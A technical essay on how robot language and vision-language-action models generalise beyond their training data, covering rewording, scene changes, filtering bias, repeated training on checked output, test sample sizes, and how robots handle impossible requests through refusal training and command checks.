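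Rewriting people's phrases improved results by 5 points, or about 22% in relative terms. A rewriter with a single generic instruction achieved roughly half of that gain, so the rules account for only part of it. The new architecture helped the weakest models most and did little for π0.5, which had been trained on far more varied data.

For skill programs, Kranti and colleagues added five template examples to each trained model's prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 68% to 82% on simple boards with human instructions but fell from 54% to 51% on repeated boards, and most of the other models got worse. There is little evidence for the obvious remedy of mixing human-written instructions into the training set, and Kranti and colleagues describe earlier block-building studies that trained on such a mix and still generalised poorly.

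### New objects, places and camera positions

Changing the scene can lower a model's success rate more than changing the wording of its instructions. According to *LIBERO-Plus*, modest changes to the camera position or the robot's starting pose cut success from 95% to below 30% for some models. *LIBERO-PRO* reports that success falls from over 90% to zero when objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings change.

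Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) reran six released models on LIBERO-Plus. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Change | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| Lighting | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Background | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Image noise | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Object layout | 86.5% | 74.9% |
| Robot's initial state | 75.1% | 38.4% |
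| Camera position | 70.6% | 64.4% |

Across all six models, scores on unchanged tasks differed by 1.6 points, average scores over these scene changes by 14.6 points, and scores on paraphrases by 31.1 points. As with the template boards, models that differ a great deal in use score almost the same on the easy test.

Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model in which a planner interprets the request first, so rewording never reaches the part that produces motion. The same model's score fell by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, when the camera moved.

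For a model that writes skill programs from text alone, a new scene means unfamiliar names and arrangements of rooms. Functions such as `is_in_room` will still be less reliable if the robot's vision gets worse. A new kind of task can be harder than a new scene. When Kranti and colleagues gave their trained models human instructions for colouring a hexagonal grid, the best model scored 11%, while a person scored 76%.

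Some apparent failures on new objects are caused by the wording of the command. In Watts and Cui's simulated tasks, π0 did 21 points worse when the objects' names were missing from its training language. Searching for the best phrasing of each task reduced the gap to 3 points. It is worth trying a few other names for an unfamiliar object before concluding that a robot can't handle it.

### Longer tasks and the model's own mistakes

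The earlier calculation assumes that steps are independent, so 98% accuracy per step gives an 82% chance of completing 10 steps and a 55% chance of completing 30. Real steps are rarely independent, and the actual chance can be higher or lower than these figures.

If errors cluster in certain tasks, long tasks succeed more often than this calculation predicts. For example, if the model makes no errors in half of all tasks and gets 96% of steps right in the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it completes 65% of 30-step tasks.

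Errors can also cause more errors. After a missed grasp, the robot may be in a state that no training example contains, where the model is much less accurate. In the extreme case, where every step after the first mistake is wrong, a 30-step task contains 7.7 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.6 if errors are independent. If the model instead repairs half of its mistakes before they matter, its effective accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99%, and 74% of 30-step tasks succeed.

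Kranti and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on simple boards with human instructions allow a rough check of the independence assumption. The last column is the accuracy per shape that would produce the observed success rate if shapes were independent.

| Shapes in the object | Success | Implied accuracy per shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 74% | 93% |
| 5 | 29% | 78% |

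If accuracy had stayed at 97% per shape, about 84% of the five-shape objects would have succeeded. Each shape must be harder to get right in a larger object, perhaps because it depends on the positions of several others. For larger objects, the people's wording also had less in common with the templates, so wording changed along with length. On repeated boards, success fell from 80% for two shapes to 43%, then rose to 46% and 59% as the objects got larger.

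Five of Wang, Rao and colleagues' six models did worst on long tasks among the four unchanged LIBERO suites. But performance on long tasks doesn't necessarily drop the most when the scene or wording changes. In *RoboSeed* (2026), such changes lowered the success rate of a model called ABot-M0 from 92.0% to 75.5% on long tasks, and from 97.6% to 75.4% on the suite whose tasks share one scene.

Tests of longer tasks can group them by number of steps and compare each group's results with the prediction from the shortest group. Tests of recovery can let the model take over after a mistake. For a model that plans one step at a time, the tester can leave a towel in the gripper or move an object during the task. Guava's training runs with deliberate mishaps can supply such states. A model that writes its whole program in advance can respond only to mistakes in the program text, so its test can supply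 opening lines that omit a `place` and count how often the model adds one before the next `pick`.

### What a filter removes from the training data

Filtering can itself cause a distribution shift, because complicated tasks fail the check more often than simple ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this bias in ROBO-INSTRUCT.

Suppose half of the instructions need 5 steps and half need 30, errors are independent, and a checker rejects any program with an error. The table shows the share of accepted programs that have 30 steps.

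| Generator's accuracy per step | One attempt | Up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 38% | 49% |
| 95% | 22% | 38% |
| 90% | 7% | 14% |

Retries restore most of the balance when the generator is good. They help less in practice than in this calculation because failures cluster in certain instructions, as ROBO-INSTRUCT's retries showed.

Training a model without one kind of task can erase its existing ability to do that task. In an appendix to the preprint by Kranti and colleagues, models trained only on simple boards scored 98% to 100% on template instructions for simple boards but 0% to 35% on those for repeated boards. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 88% on repeated boards before this training and 5% after it. In the reverse experiment, models trained only on repeated boards scored 59% to 64% on repeated boards and 0% to 51% on simple ones.

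The shift is easy to detect if the developer keeps the rejected pairs. The developer should compare instructions that end up with an accepted program against those the filter drops entirely, because an instruction whose first program is rejected still enters the training set if a later one passes. Useful measures are the number of commands, loops and rare skills, and the number of words in the request. If the filter keeps 90% of instructions with fewer than ten commands but only 55% of longer ones, the training set has become easier.

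A broader check is to train a simple classifier to predict, from the request alone, whether the filter will keep it. If the classifier does no better than chance on new requests, the filter probably isn't selecting by anything visible in the wording. If it does much better, the words it relies on will usually show which kinds of requests the filter is removing.

Some of the dropped instructions are infeasible and don't belong in the data, such as "fold the towels" for a robot that can't fold. Someone therefore has to read a sample of perhaps 100 dropped instructions and estimate how many are feasible. Hu and colleagues found that their filter hardly changed the number of different objects and places, but those counts would be the same if the filter had removed the long programs.

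A developer can compensate by giving long instructions more attempts or a stronger generator. Weighting each accepted pair by one over its group's acceptance rate also restores the original proportions, so a pair from a group with 55% acceptance counts 1.8 times. But the weights can't recover the hardest tasks in the group, and they give extra emphasis to the easier ones that were accepted.

### Repeated training on filtered output

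Once a model has learned from checked pairs, it can generate the pairs for the next round of training. Repeatedly training a model on its own unchecked output tends to degrade it (model collapse). Checking the output reduces this degradation, but only to a limited extent.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed the process in linear regression, where a model estimates a set of unknown numbers θ*. The checker has its own idea of these numbers, θ_c, and accepts an example (x, y) if

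|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

that is, if y is close enough to what the checker expects. The radius r and the noise allowance σ_c set how strict it is. The model learns only from accepted examples, generates new ones, and repeats. Early rounds can improve the estimate because the filter removes noise. In the long run, however, the estimate moves to θ_c, so the final error is the distance between θ_c and θ*. A stricter checker changes how fast this happens but not where it ends.

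Suppose the arm should release a block at a height of 10 centimetres, but the checker's acceptable range is centred on 10.5. A model that starts by releasing the block at 12 centimetres becomes more accurate as it moves towards 10.5, while one that starts at 10.1 becomes less accurate.

Yi and colleagues saw patterns consistent with the theory in image generation and in a small language model that summarises news. An image model trained on 500 handwritten digits produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds with a checker, and badly degraded ones without it. They also describe related theory in which repeatedly selecting outputs by score drives the model towards the highest-scoring answers and eliminates variety.

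*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance in mathematical reasoning similarly rose and then fell when each round used the same amount of filtered data. Increasing the amount each round gave a steadier improvement, with some decline after very long training. For a single round, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites more encouraging experiments, in which a checked subset of synthetic data beat unchecked synthetic data by a wide margin and sometimes beat the full human-written set.

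Robot programs differ greatly from linear regression, and nobody appears to have run many such rounds on them. But a robot's checker has systematic gaps. ROBO-INSTRUCT's simulator very probably accepts programs that pick up a stapler without looking for one. Each round could make that omission more common, since programs without the check are shorter and pass just as easily. The checker's pass rate would keep rising all the same. A fixed test from another source, run after every round, would show when to stop. Theory also supports keeping some human-written examples in every round.

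### How many trials a test needs

Small tests miss most of these effects. To compare two models with true success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of requests, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 60% against 70% the formula gives 353, and a slightly more exact version gives the 356 that Gao and colleagues report.

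Giving both models the same requests usually reduces the number of trials needed, because only the requests on which they disagree help show which is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point gap. The exact number depends on how often the models disagree.

| True success rates | Design | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | separate requests | about 80 per model |
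| 60% and 70% | separate requests | about 350 per model |
| 60% and 65% | separate requests | about 1,470 per model |
| 60% and 70% | same requests, models disagree on 30% | about 230 |
| 60% and 70% | same requests, models disagree on 20% | about 155 |

*RoboLab* (2026) gives the margin of error for a single success rate near 50% as about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and about 10 points with 100 trials.

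All these figures assume independent trials. If each task appears in m wordings whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n requests are equivalent to only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With RoboEval's five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, its 80 requests are equivalent to about 27. Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding wordings of the same tasks. The right sample size also depends on the claim. Watts and Cui ran each phrase in 24 scene layouts but used the number of phrases as their sample size. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, the sample size should be the number of objects.

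For the towel robot, a reasonable plan would be:

- **Wording:** 240 tasks, each once in the generator's words and once in a person's. Forty people could write six requests each after watching videos of the finished tasks. This would detect a 10-point drop if the outcome changes for up to 30% of tasks.
- **Objects and places:** 60 unfamiliar names, each substituted into a task that also runs with a familiar one, enough to detect a drop of about 20 points.
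- **Length:** 100 tasks in each of three length groups, for a margin of about 10 points per group.
- **Recovery:** 100 tasks that start just after a mistake, with the same margin.

That makes 1,000 runs. The ROBO-INSTRUCT model took 1.2 seconds to write one program, so at that speed, writing all the programs would take about 20 minutes. A symbolic simulator adds little time. Collecting the human requests would take longer than running the test.

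On a real arm, at two minutes per run, the same plan would take 33 hours. A sequential test can shorten this by checking results as they come in and stopping once the difference is clear. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra check adds another chance of a false positive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives a method that adapts the number of trials to the size of the gap, and Gao and colleagues describe a sequential test that cut the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, such as partial credit for picking up the towel but dropping it on the way. Graded scores can reduce the number of trials much further. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 graded trials established a gap that would have needed 80 trials scored only as success or failure.

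## Requests the robot cannot carry out, and checks while it runs

People will sometimes ask a robot for things it can't do, such as folding the towels or fetching one from a sauna that the building doesn't have. The robot should decline or ask a question, but a training set filtered to keep only successes may contain no examples of either.

### What filtering for success leaves out

Every instruction in ROBO-INSTRUCT's training set has a program that passed the simulator. Fine-tuning teaches a model to decline requests about as often as refusals appear in its training examples, so if there are none, fine-tuning pushes the model towards never declining.

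The claim that filtering has this effect is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on filtered skill programs with one trained on the same programs plus refusals. The effect may also be limited. Filtered data can teach a model to deal with a missing object, since a program that looks for a stapler and reports that there isn't one is a working program. It can't teach a reply to "Fold the towels", because no program fulfils that request. Unfiltered data is hardly better, since a generator that has to write programs will rarely write a refusal. But the filter discards the instructions for which every attempt failed, and these are the best raw material for examples of refusal. A developer could pair the truly impossible ones with a refusal.

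The nearest thing to a direct test is *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, in which Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. They point out that the usual training data pairs every instruction with a motion, so it has no examples of instructions to hold still. When the instruction was empty, every model started moving in all 200 episodes, and five of the six completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of them. Two versions of the GR00T model also received impossible requests, such as "eat the cream cheese". Neither ever held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

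### HEAL: tasks that don't match the scene

For models that plan in text, the most detailed study is *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It gave 12 language models a task and a list of the objects in a scene, with the states each object can be in. The models had to write goals for a separate planner, such as "the washing machine is on" or "the soap is in the washing machine". The 2,574 prompts came from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and each prompt contained one of four mismatches between task and scene.

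The main measure is the share of invented objects among all the objects a model mentions:

C = (objects mentioned that are not in the scene) / (all objects mentioned).

If a model's goals mention soap, a washing machine and a table, but the scene has only the table, C is 2/3. The results table lists C for four of the models in VirtualHome.

| Mismatch | Change to the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
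|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3.7% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Distractor | the task mentions an extra object that the scene lacks | 25.6% | 27.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Missing object | the scene lacks an object the task needs | 20.4% | 31.7% | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Synonyms | the scene uses other names, such as "pail" for "bucket" | 17.0% | 16.2% | 22.6% | 3.0% |
| Contradiction | the scene lacks everything the task needs | 38.5% | 52.6% | 36.8% | 6.0% |

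The synonym row measures a milder fault than the others, because the task is still possible and software could correct the name when a model writes "bucket" where the list has "pail". In the contradiction row, the right answer is to write no goals. Rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR, where the task descriptions are closer to the goals, but Gemma-2-9B reached 73.1% there when the scene contradicted the task.

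Chakraborty and colleagues then gave three of the smaller models feedback and let them revise their answers. Feedback that named the invented objects cut Llama-3-8B's rate in contradictory scenes from 38.5% to 17.2%, but Gemma-2-9B's fell only from 52.6% to 38.2%. The formula makes Gemma's improvement look smaller than it was, because deleting an invented object lowers both the number of invented objects and the total they are divided by. If 10 of 19 objects are invented, the rate is 52.6%, and deleting five of the invented ones lowers it only to 5/14, or 36%. A second measure, the share of the known missing objects that appear in the answer, fell by about half for Gemma, from 66.8% to 34.7%.

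The same feedback worked much better on distractors. Llama-3-8B mentioned 60.5% of them at first and none after the feedback. The model can leave a printer out of a task about shelving books and the robot can still do the task, but in a contradictory scene the model has to give up the whole task.

A plan with no invented objects can still be wrong. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and the scene had only a bathroom and a shower, one model's goal was to turn on the shower. Another model's response included a note that there was no cat to pick up and stroke, but its goal was to pick up some clothes instead. Both answers get the best possible score for invented objects, 0%, because every object in them exists. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes declined in words, while the other models at best returned an empty list of goals.

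### Newer models and a larger benchmark

The models tested in HEAL are now dated. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, though these also predate GPT-6. The test used 6,069 requests that a robot should decline or question, each paired with a photograph of a scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, declining or asking for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so in 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B in 9.2%.

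These figures include ambiguous requests as well as impossible ones. Examples are "Move that over there" without a gesture, and "the wooden block" when there are several, though some users would be happy with any block. Models questioned these ambiguous references only 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 41.3% for objects missing from the scene. Only 50 of the requests are physically infeasible in the narrow sense, like putting a keyboard inside a cup.

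GPT-5.4 declined infeasible requests less often at higher reasoning settings, and Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra deliberation produces workarounds. HEAL reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In contradictory VirtualHome scenes, the model invented 36.0% of the objects in its goals when it reasoned first and 18.4% when it did not.

On 1,000 of the requests, adding examples and a policy on when to decline to the prompt raised the share declined from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the benchmark has no valid requests, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. With the new prompt, the models may also wrongly refuse many valid requests.

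Prompting doesn't work for models that output motions. Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before each instruction, and none of their six models ever held still. SmolVLA's success rate on valid tasks also fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) found that telling eight models to check the request for false assumptions did not reliably change their behaviour.

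Hou and colleagues also show that a model can fail an impossible task without refusing it. They compared each model's motion on an impossible request with its motion on the original, valid request. Even when the model failed, it often approached the same object along a similar path. In an example from *LIBERO-PRO*, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood.

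### Training on impossible requests

Developers can instead add impossible requests to the training data and pair them with a refusal, a question or an instruction to hold still. The results depend on which requests they choose. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a GR00T model on 200 demonstrations. For 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty, vague or random one and the motion with holding still. In 1,800 episodes with such instructions, none of the copies completed a task, although the arm often drifted by 5 centimetres or more. When the request named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, however, all three always started moving, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. The copies had learned to recognise empty, vague and random instructions, but not to judge whether a task was possible.

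Refusal examples have to resemble valid requests. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, made over 14,000 defective instructions, many by changing one detail of a valid one, so that "go push the blue block" becomes "go push the orange block" in a scene without an orange block. Others ask for motions the arm can't make, or for something dangerous or irrelevant. A vision-language model learns to respond to each one with an apology and a special token that stops the arm. Defective instructions made up 30% of the training mix.

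In the test, the robot receives one defective instruction, then a series of valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. A robot that acts on the defective instruction may disturb the scene and disrupt the later tasks. The table compares success on the first valid task with and without the defective instruction.

| System | Valid tasks only | Defective instruction first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor, a motion model | 65.2% | 43.7% | 21.5 points |
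| The same model, with GPT-4o screening instructions | 65.2% | 64.3% | 0.9 points |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 6.6 points |

RationalVLA has the highest success rate, but the defective instruction lowers its rate more than it does for the system screened by GPT-4o. Most of its lead must therefore come from handling the unfamiliar wording better. It also wrongly refused at most 4.3% of first tasks in familiar wording, since it completed 95.7% of them.

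In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to correct the user and suggest an alternative. They inserted false requests at 10% of the steps in simulated demonstrations of nine tasks. Some were plausible, such as "open the middle block" in front of a set of drawers, and others were absurd, such as "open the top elephant". According to the project page, *IVA*, the model detected 100% of the plausible requests and 97.8% of the absurd ones. On valid requests it succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with 38.7% for a similar model without this training.

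That comparison rules out a very high rate of wrong refusals, but not a moderate one. If the model refused 5% of valid requests, its success rate would fall by only about 2 points, which is well within the margin of error of more than 8 points on each of the two rates.

### The cost of wrong refusals

Wrong refusals matter because most requests are valid. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are impossible, and a robot declines 95% of those but also 5% of the valid ones. It then declines about 48 impossible requests and 48 valid ones, so half of its refusals are wrong.

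Jang and colleagues measured how often a gate placed in front of the robot model wrongly stops valid requests. The gate compares the model's first planned motion with the one it would make for an empty instruction. If the two are nearly the same, the instruction had almost no effect, and the gate keeps the arm still. In five of the six models, the gate stopped 96% to 100% of empty, vague or nonsense inputs and wrongly stopped 0% to 5% of valid requests. In π0.5, it wrongly stopped 22% of valid requests, many of them for the task that π0.5 tends to do anyway. The gate can't be expected to stop a request for a missing object, because such a request changes the planned motion.

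A question inconveniences the user less than a refusal. If a robot asks "Do you mean the red mug?" when it should have known, the user loses a few seconds but still gets the mug.

### Restricting the format and matching names

A model that never declines a request can still be safe if other software checks its commands before the robot moves. Such checks are needed anyway, because 17% of the programs generated by ROBO-INSTRUCT's trained model stopped with an error.

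The simplest check is on the format of the model's output. The developer specifies the allowed skills and the type of each argument. Software can then block any next token that would break the format, or let the model write freely and afterwards fit the result to the specification, repairing small errors such as a missing bracket. *Taming the LLM* (2026) takes the second approach for a household robot and reports that it was 11% more dependable than blocking tokens. With a model fine-tuned on synthetic data and running on the robot's own computer, the system handled 96.5% of varied commands correctly, compared with 29.6% without fine-tuning and 90.4% for a leading cloud model. The commands come from a RoboCup@Home task, so the score mostly measures how well the system understands familiar kinds of errands.

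Blocking tokens can hide an impossible request. Suppose that for "Fold the towels" a model gives `fold` a probability of 0.90, `pick` 0.05, `place` 0.03 and `say` 0.02. The robot has no `fold` command, so the software blocks that token and rescales the other probabilities to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The most likely output is now `pick("towel")`, which is a valid command but not what the user asked for. Without the restriction, `fold` would have caused an error that someone could notice. The format should therefore include a command for declining, such as `cannot_do(reason)`, and the training data should contain examples of its use.

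The next check matches the names in a command to the objects the robot knows. *Taming the LLM* does this with vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The software compares the vector for "bucket" with the vector for each known object and finds that "pail" is close. This would repair most of the synonym errors in HEAL. However, some object is always the closest, even if the one the user wants isn't there, so the software needs a minimum similarity, below which it reports no match. If the minimum is too low, the software may match a request for the washing machine to the shower, and if it is too high, the software won't accept "pail" for "bucket".

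### A kitchen robot with typed skill calls

*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) combines several such checks on a real arm that pours water, coffee beans and other things. Claude Sonnet 4 interprets the request and can only call skills with typed arguments, such as a pour with a target object, a tilt angle and a duration. It never outputs positions or motions.

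Before any motion planning, the software checks each call for three things:

- all the required arguments are there and have the right type;
- numbers such as the tilt angle are within fixed limits;
- the object is one that the camera system has found in the scene.

If someone asks the robot to pour coffee "into the cup" and there are two cups, the model may look at the scene again or ask the user which one, but it can't move the arm until it has identified the right cup. If it can't, the task stops.

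A valid call then goes to a motion planner, which breaks it into stages such as approach, grasp, lift and retreat. The planner discards grasps that the arm can't reach. The software simulates the whole motion in a 3D model of the scene, built from the camera's measurements, and sends it to the arm only if there is no collision. If the motion fails, the language model receives a standard error message such as "target unreachable", and the system can try again or ask the user.

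This adds the geometry that a symbolic simulator leaves out. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) addresses the symbolic part by placing a planner with explicit rules around a language model.

Hong and colleagues ran four pouring tasks ten times each. They compared the full system with a fixed script, a version in which the language model chose the order of the actions, and a version that could not retry.

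| Task | Full system | Fixed script | Model chooses the order | No retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 25.0% |

The last column is the most relevant to impossible requests. The system succeeded in 29 of 40 trials with retries and in 10 without them. Many of the planner's failures were temporary, for example because it had started from a grasp the arm couldn't reach when another would have worked. A robot that declined after its first failed plan would have refused a large share of the requests it could carry out.

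All four tasks were possible, so these results don't show how often the checks would stop an impossible one. The checks also depend on the accuracy of the 3D model. In a separate test with fruit, the system succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the other, its estimate of a position near the edge of the camera's view was wrong, and the arm hit something even though the planned motion had passed the collision check. Once the arm is moving, the system gets no feedback that it could use to correct such an error.

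### One impossible request, check by check

Suppose a household robot has the eight RoboEval skills and a ninth, `turn_on(object)`. Someone asks it to turn on the washing machine. The robot has seen a shower, a basin and two towels, but no washing machine. The table shows the result of each check for the obvious command and for the substitute from HEAL.

| Check | `turn_on("washing machine")` | `turn_on("shower")` |
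|---|---|---|
| Format: the skill exists and has one object | passes | passes |
| Name: the robot has seen the object | fails | passes |
| Preconditions: the object is off and the robot is next to it | not reached | passes |
| Motion: the arm can reach the control without a collision | not reached | passes |
| Request: the object is the one the user named | not reached | fails |

The name check stops the obvious command, and what happens next depends on the error handling. If the software sends the model the list of known objects and asks for another plan, the model may well choose the shower. Only the last check would stop that command, and most systems don't have it, so their robots would turn on the water. Verify2Act carries out the best plan even when none passes, which would be a bad rule here for the same reason.

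A simple rule prevents this. The robot may replan on its own when it has trouble carrying out the task, such as a blocked path or an unreachable grasp, but it has to ask before replacing the requested object with another, unless the two names mean the same thing. Here it could say "I can't find a washing machine. Is it in another room?"

The question is better than a flat refusal because the robot may not have seen everything. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark in which robots search for objects that may not exist, warns that simply adding a "not found" action can make a robot give up too early. It also cites a study in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven attempts.

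Suppose the user answers that the machine is in the basement, and is wrong one time in seven. The robot goes there and calls `is_in_room("washing machine")`, which returns false. If the robot's vision overlooks an object that is there 10% of the time, the probability that the machine is really absent is

(1/7) / (1/7 + 6/7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63.

Declining at this point would be wrong more than a third of the time. If the robot looks again from another angle, with an independent 10% chance of a miss, and still finds nothing, the probability that declining is correct rises to about 94%. The robot can then report that it looked in the basement twice and found no washing machine, so the user can correct any mistake.
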